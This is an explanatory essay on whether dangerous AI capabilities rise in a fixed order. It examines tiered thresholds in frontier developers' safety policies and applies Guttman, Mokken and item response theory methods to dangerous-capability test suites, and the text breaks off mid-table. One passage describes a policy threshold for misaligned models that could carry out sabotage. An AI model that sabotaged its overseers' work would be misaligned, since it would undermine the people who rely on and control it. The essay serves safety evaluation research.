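# Do dangerous AI capabilities form one ordered scale or several?

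## What dangerous-capability tests and tiered thresholds assume

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do things that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, and sometimes during training, and say they will put stronger safeguards in place for more capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

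The policies use different vocabulary but share much of their structure. A typical policy covers several domains, which are fields of dangerous capability such as biology, cyber (hacking), autonomy, persuasion or AI research. Within each domain, the developer describes one or more tiers, which are named levels of capability with safeguards attached. A model enters a tier when it crosses that tier's threshold. Testers check whether it has crossed using a dangerous-capability suite, which is a set of tasks in one or more domains.

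Tiered thresholds assume that dangerous capabilities follow some kind of order. A developer who finds that a model cannot do the easier tasks in a domain will normally conclude that it cannot do the harder ones either. Developers sometimes also infer a model's capabilities in one domain from its results in another, or its capabilities in every domain from general benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge and reasoning). These inferences save much testing, but they can be wrong.

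### What a suite contains

Many biology tasks test practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests, written by domain experts, that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from ideation to release, and include troubleshooting laboratory processes. A troubleshooting question describes a failed procedure and asks for the likely cause. A cyber task usually gives the model a command line and a target, such as flawed software or a simulated company network, and the model succeeds if it breaks in. For autonomy, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points to SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects that the model must resolve by editing the code. An AI research task might give the model a training program and a fixed computing budget, then score how much faster or better the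 program runs afterwards.

All of these are proxies for harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, pictures the gap between proxy and harm as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The rungs are the money, materials, skills and access that the actor already has, plus whatever the model can add. A state laboratory starts higher than a novice, so the same model can bring the laboratory to the gate and leave the novice far below it. Two biology studies that CSIS cites show that help with one rung can still leave people far from the gate. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants,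 models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure.

Testers can try to cover more of that distance. They can run what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, which checks a skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a long stretch of the sequence, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates. These studies are slow and expensive, which is one reason developers rely on automated tests and inferences from them.

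A score alone also does not determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance and can add what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), such tests may miss emerging risks or may be too conservative relative to the real threshold of concern. The company now argues its case from whatever evidence is relevant. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in February, on the page where it logs changes to the policy, that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold had come to depend on more subjective assessments than it would like.

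### How three developers define their tiers

OpenAI has kept named levels, with two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three domains. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical when it presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

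| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
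| AI self-improvement | Matches the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, and commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. The 2025 version of the framework dropped the lower levels, "low" and "medium", because they had played no part in the company's work. It also removed persuasion from the framework and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics without tiers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the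 framework would change. The company still used the existing tiers in September, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cyber, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic started with a single scale and has been moving away from it. Its first policy, in 2023, applied the term AI Safety Level (ASL) to both models and safeguards, so each model had one overall level. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to safeguards so that it could match them to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each next level by the time it had built models at the current one, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

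Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. It sets out four thresholds, each in its own row of a table:

- *Non-novel chemical or biological weapons.* The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage.
- *Novel chemical or biological weapons.* A well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.
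- *Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.* People rely heavily on the model and give it extensive access, and it is plausible that it could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
- *Automated research and development.* The model could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research.

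Cyber has no row of its own. The row on misaligned systems combines capability with usage, so a model can cross that threshold when people start to trust it with more, even if its capabilities haven't changed. Anthropic now uses the safety levels mainly to name existing protections, such as the "ASL-3" package of filters and security controls. For future capabilities, it now states what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

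By contrast, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a level. The framework's main tiers are Critical Capability Levels, which mark the threats that call for the strictest governance and mitigation. On April 17, 2026, the company introduced Tracked Capability Levels "in certain domains" (Google DeepMind, 2025, in an update to its announcement of the framework's third version). According to the summary in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation, when the risk is significant but the model has not yet reached the critical level.

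### Three claims about order

Talk of capability levels can involve any of three claims. *Order within a domain* means that a model that passes a harder task or tier in a domain also passes the easier ones. *Order across domains* means that all models cross the thresholds of different domains in the same sequence, for instance cyber, then biology, then AI research. *One index for all domains* means that you can tell from a single general score where a model stands in every domain.

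If an index worked perfectly, models would also cross the thresholds in a fixed order, because each threshold would correspond to a value of the index and every model would pass the lower values first. But a fixed order would not imply a perfect index. Models might always cross the cyber threshold before the biology threshold, with a gap of weeks for one company's models and years for another's, so anyone who knew the order would still have to test for biology.

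A policy with separate thresholds for each domain assumes only that capabilities are ordered within each domain. OpenAI can rate a model Critical in cyber and below High in biology without contradiction, because it tests each domain separately and attaches separate safeguards to each. A rating of "High" in two domains means a comparable kind of increase in risk, not equal ability. Some rules that span domains also work without an order between them. For example, OpenAI asks for a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked domain, and this works whichever domain reaches the threshold first. Such a design fits CSIS's view that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains as they become more intelligent.

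All three frameworks rely on models reaching lower capability levels within a domain before higher ones. If a model's scores stay below OpenAI's indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. When the tests target High, this amounts to inferring that a model without High capability also lacks Critical capability. Google DeepMind's tracked levels give early warning only if models reach them before the critical levels. Anthropic builds its protections against novel weapons by extending those for non-novel weapons to more uses, which makes sense if models that reach the novel threshold have already passed the non-novel one.

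The lower biology tiers concern help for novices with known threats, while the upper ones concern help for experts with new threats. A model could be good at designing new threats but bad at teaching novices. CSIS describes work from 2026 in which researchers used genomic language models, which are trained on DNA sequences, to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses. These viruses are not weapons, and the work took expert staff and extensive laboratory screening. But a model that can write genomes and cannot explain a laboratory step to a beginner has an ability closer to the upper tier than to the lower. General-purpose chatbots, which the frameworks mostly cover, are less likely to have such uneven abilities.

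OpenAI's Critical tiers also join different abilities with "or", so a model needs only one of them to qualify. One model might enter the biology tier by helping an expert invent a threat and another by running laboratory equipment unaided, even if neither can do what the other does. The tier therefore sorts models by the safeguards they need, and we can infer less from it about their other abilities.

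Some rules do depend on the stronger claims. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats are potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results as indicators for both. This applies the one-index claim to two fields, and it could miss a model that is unusually strong in chemistry. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the AI research threshold, regardless of its other capabilities. This status requires outside review when a risk report is significantly redacted, and it brings commitments to delay development in certain competitive situations. Anthropic singles out AI research because it could speed up every other threat, an argument about consequences that does not require capabilities to appear in a fixed order. But the label is a reliable marker of general danger only if models do not reach the novel-weapons threshold much earlier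 than the AI research one. A model that did so would get the protections for novel weapons but not the automatic review, although Anthropic's oversight trust could still ask for one.

The one-index claim is most explicit in a common shortcut that the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. The developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe, and if the new model is broadly weaker, treats it as safe too. The Forum recommends using benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, scientific understanding and general problem-solving for this comparison. It argues that these correlate strongly with performance in specialised domains and so reduce the need to test each domain exhaustively. But it cautions that two models may perform similarly on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow field that matters for risk.

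### Rising together without a fixed sequence

The Forum's argument relies on correlation, which is different from order. In an invented example, two companies, A and B, each release four models. Testers score every model from 0 to 100 in biology and in cyber, and the threshold in each domain is 60.

| Release | A: biology | A: cyber | B: biology | B: cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
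| 2 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 65 | 55 | 55 | 65 |
| 4 | 85 | 75 | 75 | 85 |

Within each company, biology and cyber abilities rise in perfect step, and across all eight models their correlation is 0.92. But company A's third model has crossed the biology threshold and not the cyber threshold, while company B's third model has done the opposite, so the two domains rank these models differently. Averaging the two scores gives both models exactly 60, so the average can't be used to tell which one needs safeguards against biological misuse and which needs safeguards against hacking.

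The same table shows that the Forum's shortcut works when one model is clearly weaker than the other. Every second-release model scores below every third-release model in both domains, because the jump between releases is larger than either company's lean towards one domain. This supports the Forum's suggestion to use relative assessments mainly for models behind the frontier. The shortcut is less reliable between models of similar general strength, and near a threshold.

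The sequence also depends on where the thresholds lie. If the cyber threshold is lowered from 60 to 25 and the scores stay the same, both companies cross it with their second release. Company A crosses the biology threshold with its third release and company B with its fourth, so both cross the cyber threshold first. The correlation is still 0.92 because its calculation uses only the scores.

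## Scalability coefficients: counting violations of the order

Two sets of scores can correlate strongly without following any fixed sequence, so testing for order requires checking which tasks each model passes. Researchers who write exams and questionnaires have had methods for this since the 1940s. They rank the tasks from easiest to hardest by the share of test-takers who pass, then count Guttman errors, which are cases where a test-taker fails an easier task but passes a harder one. A scalability coefficient compares that count with the number expected if the tasks were unrelated.

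The methods are best suited to testing whether capabilities within a domain are ordered, because a tester can treat the tests for successive tiers as tasks of rising difficulty. Testers can also pool tasks from several domains to look for an order across them.

### Guttman's scalogram and the 0.90 rule

The coefficients grew out of work by Louis Guttman, an American social scientist who studied attitude surveys. In a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a task also passes every easier one, so you can tell which tasks someone passed from the number they passed. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003) illustrates this with an invented survey of six political activities. Everyone in it who has run for office, for example, has also campaigned, gone to a party meeting and voted in three kinds of election.

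Three pass-or-fail tasks, A, B and C in order of difficulty, have eight possible results. Only four fit the scale: no passes, A alone, A and B, or all three. Guttman checked for this with a scalogram, a table with tasks in columns and test-takers in rows, both sorted by number of passes. In perfect data the passes form a triangle without gaps. Here is a scalogram for ten invented AI models, in which models with the same results share a row:

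| Models | A | B | C | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| 1 (model Y) | pass | fail | pass | 2 |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| 1 (model X) | fail | pass | fail | 1 |
| 1 | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
| *Models that passed* | 8 | 5 | 3 | |

Two models break the pattern. Model X passed B but failed the easier task A, and model Y passed C but failed the easier task B.

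Guttman summarised such tables with the coefficient of reproducibility, which measures how well a test-taker's total predicts the individual results:

Reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ total responses)

Douglas Coleman, quoted in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, gives the usual rule that reproducibility should be at least 0.90. The ten models gave 30 responses. Models X and Y would each fit the scale if one response were changed, so there are two errors. Reproducibility is therefore 28/30, or 0.93, and the three tasks meet Guttman's standard.

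Another way to count errors is to compare each model's results with what a perfect scale would give for the same number of passes. Model X passed one task, which should have been A, so its results differ in two places, A and B. Model Y passed two tasks, which should have been A and B, and its results also differ in two places. With four errors, reproducibility is 26/30, or 0.87, and the same tasks fall short. According to *Stochastic Guttman Order*, the scalogram programs in two statistical packages, SAS and SPSS-X, count this way by default.

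Whichever rule is used to count errors, reproducibility can also be high for unrelated tasks if one is very easy and the other very hard. Suppose that 90 of 100 models pass an easy task, 10 pass a hard one, and passing one task is independent of passing the other. We would expect nine of the 10 models that pass the hard task to pass the easy one too, leaving only one that violates the order. One error in 200 responses gives a reproducibility of 0.995, so the tasks look almost perfectly ordered even though they are unrelated.

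Later researchers tried to correct for this by measuring how well they could predict the responses without knowing anyone's total. They guess the more common result for each task, and call the share of correct guesses the minimum marginal reproducibility. An older "coefficient of scalability" takes the scale's improvement over this minimum and divides it by the largest improvement possible. *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a handout from California State University, Northridge, calculates it for ten people and five questions. Reproducibility is 0.90 and the minimum is 0.60, so the coefficient is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The correction doesn't go far enough, though, because the coefficient is still 0.95 for the unrelated tasks with pass rates of 90% and 10%, where the minimum is 0.90.

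### Loevinger's H

The psychologist Jane Loevinger found a better baseline in the late 1940s: the number of Guttman errors that would occur if the tasks were unrelated. Take an easier task i and a harder task j. If N models take both, and shares pᵢ and pⱼ pass them, the expected number of errors is

Eᵢⱼ = N × (1 − pᵢ) × pⱼ

With Oᵢⱼ for the number of errors that testers actually observe, the scalability coefficient for the pair is

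Hᵢⱼ = 1 − Oᵢⱼ ÷ Eᵢⱼ

H is 1 if there are no errors, 0 if there are as many as chance would produce, and negative if there are more. The unrelated tasks that reached a reproducibility of 0.995 have an H of 0.

In an example from van Schuur, 60 of 100 people say yes to an easier question and 20 say yes to a harder one. An error is a yes to the harder question and a no to the easier one. If the questions were unrelated, we would expect 8 errors (40 × 20 ÷ 100). There are only 2, so H is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Dividing the covariance of the two questions (0.06) by the largest covariance possible with these proportions of yes answers (0.08) gives the same result.

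The ordinary correlation between these questions is only 0.31, and even with no errors it couldn't exceed 0.41, because the questions differ so much in difficulty. Tests for tiers differ in difficulty by design, so we can learn little about order from a low correlation between them. Methods built on correlations can go wrong for the same reason. Van Schuur ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the main dimensions of variation, on the invented survey of political participation and found two sizeable components. One held the three common activities and the other the three rare ones, even though the data contained no Guttman errors.

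To get H for a single task, you add up the errors in every pair that includes it:

Hᵢ = 1 − (sum of Oᵢⱼ over all other tasks j) ÷ (sum of Eᵢⱼ over all other tasks j)

For the whole set, the sums run over all pairs:

H = 1 − (sum of all Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of all Eᵢⱼ)

The ten models give these results:

| Pair | Observed errors | Expected errors | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
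| B and C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| All pairs | 2 | 3.1 | 0.355 |

H is 0.38 for task A, 0.20 for B and 0.52 for C. B has the lowest value, and both errors involve it. Results on A don't help predict results on B, which we could not have known from the reproducibility of 0.93.

### Mokken's cut-offs

Robert Mokken built a full method of scale analysis around H in 1971. *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) gives the rules of thumb that researchers now use. A scale is weak if H is from 0.3 up to 0.4, medium from 0.4 up to 0.5, and strong at 0.5 or more. Tasks with an H below 0.3 do not form a scale.

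The three invented tasks have an overall H of 0.355, which is high enough for a weak scale. But Mokken's definition also requires a positive H for every pair and an H of at least 0.3 for every task. The pair A and B has an H of 0 and task B has an H of only 0.20, so the tasks fail both requirements, and a report of the overall H alone would not show this.

The cut-offs come from survey research, where the aim is usually to rank people, and a few odd response patterns do little harm. A safety tester has more reason to worry about the exceptions. Some algebra on the definition of H gives the share of models that pass a harder task among those that fail an easier one:

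Share = (1 − Hᵢⱼ) × pⱼ

Suppose 30% of models pass the upper-tier test, and H between that test and the lower-tier test is 0.5, which is "strong" by Mokken's rule. Then 15% of the models that fail the lower test would pass the upper one. To bring that down to 1%, H would have to be about 0.97. A developer who skips the upper test whenever a model fails the lower one therefore needs a much higher H than a survey researcher does.

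H is unreliable when there are few models. A and C have an H of 1, but we would expect only 0.6 errors even if the tasks were unrelated, and with these pass counts chance would produce no errors 47% of the time. Van Schuur describes a significance test whose statistic, for a pair of tasks, is the correlation multiplied by √(N − 1). For a whole set of tasks, the test's version of this statistic is 0.93 with the ten models, well below the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level (one-sided). About 30 models with the same proportions of results would reach that threshold. The test assumes a large sample, so these figures are rough.

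A single grading mistake can also change the conclusion. If model X passed task A but the grading software recorded a failure, correcting the record would give A nine passes and leave only one Guttman error. H for the set would rise from 0.355 (weak) to 0.57 (strong), and every task and pair of tasks would meet Mokken's requirements.

Researchers can count errors by test-taker as well as by task. If five tasks are ordered from easiest to hardest, someone who passes only the first, third and fifth makes three Guttman errors, and someone who passes only the three hardest makes six. Sijtsma and van der Ark recommend running the analysis with and without unusual test-takers to see whether a few of them account for the result. In a dangerous-capability suite, though, a model with many errors might be the one that testers most need to find, such as a specialised biology model that can do advanced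 tasks but fails basic ones. Leaving that model out would raise H and hide an exception to the order.

### Ordering models and ordering tasks

Mokken's method includes two statistical models, and they support different conclusions. The *monotone homogeneity* model has three assumptions:

- One latent ability, usually written θ, explains the results.
- The chance of passing any task stays the same or rises as θ rises, and never falls.
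- Among test-takers with the same θ, the result on one task gives no information about the result on another. Statisticians call this local independence.

If these hold, a researcher can use total scores to rank test-takers by ability. To check the second assumption for a given question, a researcher can group people by their scores on all the other questions and compare the groups' answers. Van Schuur does this for 1,019 Dutch people who answered nine questions about religious belief. The share who believe in reincarnation rises from 7% in the group with the fewest other beliefs to 98% in the second-highest group, then falls to 93% in the highest. The fall is statistically significant, so a researcher might remove the question. Each group had at least 100 people, but testers of dangerous capabilities seldom have results from 100 models in total.

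The *double monotonicity* model adds a fourth assumption, that tasks keep the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. If task i is easier than task j at one level of ability θ, then the chance of passing it, Pᵢ(θ), must be at least as high as Pⱼ(θ) at every other level. On a graph of these chances against ability, the curves for different tasks may touch but never cross.

Tiers need this fourth assumption. Monotone homogeneity lets a developer say that one model is more capable than another. It doesn't let the developer say that a model which fails the lower tier's test is unlikely to pass the upper tier's. Suppose testers try 200 weak and 200 strong models on one test for each tier, with these pass rates:

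| | Lower-tier test | Upper-tier test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 20% | 0% |
| Strong models | 90% | 95% |
| All models | 55% | 47.5% |

The chance of passing rises with ability on both tests. The lower-tier test is easier overall, but the upper-tier test is easier for strong models. This could happen if the lower-tier test has a few badly graded tasks that even very good models fail. If results are independent among models of equal strength, we would expect 19 strong models to pass only the upper-tier test and 9 to pass only the lower-tier one. H is 0.78 even though the order reverses among the strong models, which matter most for safety.

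H cannot reveal this kind of crossing. Sijtsma and van der Ark point out that tasks can have the same H whether or not their curves cross, and that researchers often overlook this. Of the 91 papers they found that used Mokken's method, 97% reported scalability coefficients, but only 22% reported checking whether the order of the items was the same for everyone. Their worked example uses answers from 541 heart patients to the DS14, a personality questionnaire with 14 questions. The seven questions about negative feelings have an H of 0.55, and the seven about social inhibition have an H of 0.52. But on the strictest test, only four of the 14 questions showed no sign of breaking a common order.

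Testers can look for crossing by comparing subgroups, such as models from different developers, to see whether the tasks have the same order of difficulty in each. They can also count how many models pass both tasks in each pair. Under double monotonicity, fewer models should pass both tasks in harder pairs. In the ten-model example, 2 models pass both B and C, 3 pass both A and C, and 4 pass both A and B, which fits this pattern. But with so few results, testers could easily miss a real crossing.

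A developer needs both a stable order of difficulty and a high H to infer anything about the upper tier from a failure at the lower one. Suppose every model had a 60% chance of passing the lower-tier test and a 50% chance of passing the upper one. The lower test would be easier for every model, but a fifth of them would fail it and pass the upper test, and H would be 0.

### A high H with more than one ability

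If a single ability explains all the results, H cannot be negative for any pair, except by chance. But H can also be non-negative for every pair when more than one ability explains the results. Smits, Timmerman and Meijer (2012) warn in *Exploratory Mokken Scale Analysis as a Dimensionality Assessment Tool* that scalability does not imply unidimensionality.

The reason is that separate abilities often rise together. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, work out what happens when several abilities affect each question. To a first approximation, the covariance between questions i and j has the same sign as

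λᵢᵀ Σ λⱼ

Here λᵢ lists how strongly question i draws on each ability, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the abilities. If the abilities correlate positively, and more of an ability never makes a question harder, then the covariance between two questions is positive. So is H, which is that covariance divided by its maximum.

Suppose 100 models each take one biology test and one cyber test. Forty pass both, 40 fail both, 12 pass only the biology test and 8 pass only the cyber test. The biology test is slightly easier, with 52 passes to 48, so the 8 models that pass only the cyber test are Guttman errors. Unrelated tests would produce about 23 errors, so H is 0.65, which makes the two tests a strong scale by Mokken's rule. But 20 of the models are dangerous in only one domain, and we can't tell which domain from a total score of one pass.

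The DS14 shows the same thing in real data. Its designer meant it to measure two traits, yet all 14 questions together have an H of 0.36, enough for a weak scale by the overall cut-off. The full set narrowly fails Mokken's definition because two pairs of questions have a negative H. Sijtsma and van der Ark ran a selection procedure that starts with the pair of questions with the highest H, adds questions one at a time as long as each meets a chosen cut-off, then tries to build further scales from the rest. At every cut-off up to the customary 0.30, it put 13 of the 14 questions into one scale. The two traits separated only at 0.40, so Sijtsma and van der Ark advise running the procedure twelve times, with cut-offs from 0 to 0.55, and watching whether one large scale shrinks or splits into several.

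The result also depends on who takes the test, and H can change a great deal with the choice of AI models.

### Tasks that form a chain

Some tests produce a perfect H whatever the models' abilities are. In a chain of steps, a test-taker can only attempt a step after completing the one before. Tutz (2019), in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, uses the sum √(9.0/0.3 − 5) as an example. You have to divide, then subtract, then take the square root. If Y is the number of steps completed, θ the ability and δᵣ the difficulty of step r, the chance of completing step r after reaching it is

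P(Y ≥ r | Y ≥ r − 1) = F(θ − δᵣ)

where F is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Nothing in this model requires later steps to be harder. The third step could be much easier than the second, but nobody can pass it without having passed the second. The only possible results are a run of passes followed by a run of failures, so there are no Guttman errors and H is 1.

Many cyber tests have this form. A model might have to get into a simulated company network before it can search the files there. Suppose half of 100 models can break in, half can find the valuable files, and the two skills are unrelated. If every model has to start outside the network, 50 complete the first step and 25 complete both. There are no Guttman errors, compared with 12.5 expected by chance from these pass counts, so H is 1. If the testers instead give each model a separate file-search task that starts inside the network,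 25 models pass it and fail the break-in. Those 25 errors equal the number expected by chance, so H is 0.

The second result matters for safety because an attacker who already has a stolen password only needs a model that can do the later step. The chain violates local independence because whether a model completes step two depends on whether it completed step one as well as on its ability. To get evidence about order, a tester therefore has to let models attempt each step separately.

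Tier ratings are also ordered by construction. Van Schuur explains this for survey questions with ranked answers, such as "none at all", "not very much", "quite a bit" and "a great deal". Anyone who chooses the top answer automatically passes every point below it. If a developer gives each model one rating per domain, a model rated Critical counts as having passed High, even if nobody ran the tests for High. Evidence for the order has to come from separate results on each tier's tests.

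### Scalability in AI benchmarks

No published study appears to report a value of H for a dangerous-capability suite or any other set of AI tasks. Researchers have used Mokken's method in studies about AI, but to measure users' attitudes and habits rather than what the models can do. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports H values from 0.42 to 0.64 for individual questions that asked people how much they depend on language models.

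The closest work on AI models uses scalability to find faulty test questions. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a measure called the signed isotonic R². They take two questions, i and j, and find the function of the score on i that best predicts the score on j, allowing only functions that never decrease. They then calculate the share of the variation in j that this function explains:

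R²(i→j) = 1 − Σ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² ÷ Σ(yⱼ − ȳⱼ)²

Here, yⱼ is a model's actual score on question j, ŷⱼ is the predicted score, ȳⱼ is the average score, and the sums run over all models. Each R² then gets a plus sign if models that do better on i tend to do better on j, and a minus sign if they tend to do worse. Each question's final score is its average signed R² with all the others. Human reviewers check the questions with the lowest averages first. A question with the wrong answer marked as correct will often have a negative average, because the best models answer it correctly and are marked wrong.

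Hardy and colleagues tested the measure on three benchmarks in which earlier researchers had identified bad questions: HS Math (high-school mathematics), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and five subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random bad question as more suspicious than a random good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

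| Method | HS Math | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary correlation between questions | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |

The new measure, the signed isotonic R², came first on HS Math and within about 0.01 of the best method on the other two. Its lead over ordinary correlation is small because, for questions with only right and wrong answers, it equals the square of the correlation with the sign kept. It adds more when questions allow partial credit.

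The researchers also drew 20 random subsamples of 50 models and 200 questions from each benchmark, to imitate the small samples common in AI testing. They compared more than 100 statistics by average rank. The signed isotonic R² had the best average rank, 12.67, while Loevinger's H for individual questions averaged 35.33. The researchers published these rankings but not the values of H, so we cannot tell from the results how well the questions in any benchmark form a scale.

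H is still the better measure for tiers, because the signed isotonic R² is lower when tasks differ in difficulty. If 90% of models pass an easy task, 10% pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard task also passes the easy one, the order is perfect and H is 1. The signed isotonic R² is only about 0.01, so a tester who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the two tiers are not in order.

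Hardy and colleagues assume that one ability dominates in AI models. They argue that language models share a basic training task, predicting the next piece of internet text, and that this probably outweighs the effects of later training. They describe MMLU as a check on the assumption because it covers several subjects. Their measure does find bad questions in MMLU, but it could also find them if the models had several abilities that rise together, since good questions would still correlate positively. The assumption is plausible for general benchmarks but needs separate evidence for dangerous capabilities.

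Bad questions are worth screening out because they can badly distort results. Truong and colleagues used a related statistic, the sum of each question's covariances with the others, to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, including safety tests. Up to 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. They report that removing faulty questions from GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

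In a dangerous-capability suite, though, a question that doesn't fit with the rest may be sound. Hardy and colleagues count a question as bad if it draws on skills outside the ability the test is meant to measure. In a suite that mostly covers laboratory troubleshooting, a question about designing a new virus might be bad in this sense, but it might also be the only one that detects a separate danger. If testers removed every such question, H would rise and the suite would seem to measure one ability. Hardy and colleagues recommend applying their measure within topics when a test covers several distinct abilities, but testers would first have to work out how many abilities it covers.

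## Multidimensional item response theory: estimating how many abilities there are

Item response theory (IRT) can help testers work out how many abilities a suite covers. They write a formula for the chance that an AI model passes each task, given the model's abilities and the task's properties, and fit it to a table of passes and failures. If a formula with two abilities fits much better than a formula with one, the suite probably measures more than one ability. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, most large national and international school assessments use IRT. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies it to up to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks.

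### Formulas with one ability

The formulas all use the logistic function, F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. F(0) is 0.50, F(1) is 0.73, F(2) is 0.88 and F(−2) is 0.12.

The simplest is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model:

P = F(θ − b)

P is the chance of a pass, θ is the AI model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The curves of P against θ for different tasks have the same shape and never cross, so the tasks keep the same order of difficulty for every AI model, as tiers require.

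The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability:

P = F(a(θ − b))

Under the 2PL, the curves can cross. Suppose a lower-tier test has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, while an upper-tier test has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. An AI model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of passing the lower test and a 27% chance of passing the upper one. An AI model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance on the lower test and a 95% chance on the upper one. A tester who fits the 2PL can spot this crossing, which Loevinger's H would miss. A three-parameter model (3PL) also adds a floor for lucky guesses, so even a very weak AI model can have a 25% chance on a question with four options.

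The ability scale has no natural zero. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) explains that you can shift or stretch the scale without changing any of the predicted probabilities. Researchers often set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 2 means two standard deviations above the average of the AI models in the sample, which may be weak or strong as a group. The paper also warns that precise estimates of difficulty and discrimination require many different AI models. Running the same model repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add a new test-taker.

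### Compensatory and conjunctive formulas

In multidimensional IRT (MIRT), each AI model has several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θₖ. The compensatory form of the 2PL adds them up:

P = F(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₖθₖ + d)

Each a is now a loading, which measures how strongly the task draws on one ability, and a higher d makes the task easier. With only one ability, the formula is the ordinary 2PL, with d equal to −ab. Because it adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

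The conjunctive form multiplies a separate curve for each ability:

P = F(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × F(a₂(θ₂ − b₂)) × … × F(aₖ(θₖ − bₖ))

The product can't be larger than its smallest factor. An AI model that is very weak in one ability will therefore usually fail, however strong it is in the others, as Briggs explains in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*.

The difference matters for a task that mixes domains, such as breaking into a laboratory's network and interpreting the experimental data there. Here are three invented AI models:

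| AI model | Cyber ability | Biology ability | Pure cyber task | Pure biology task | Mixed task, compensatory | Mixed task, conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
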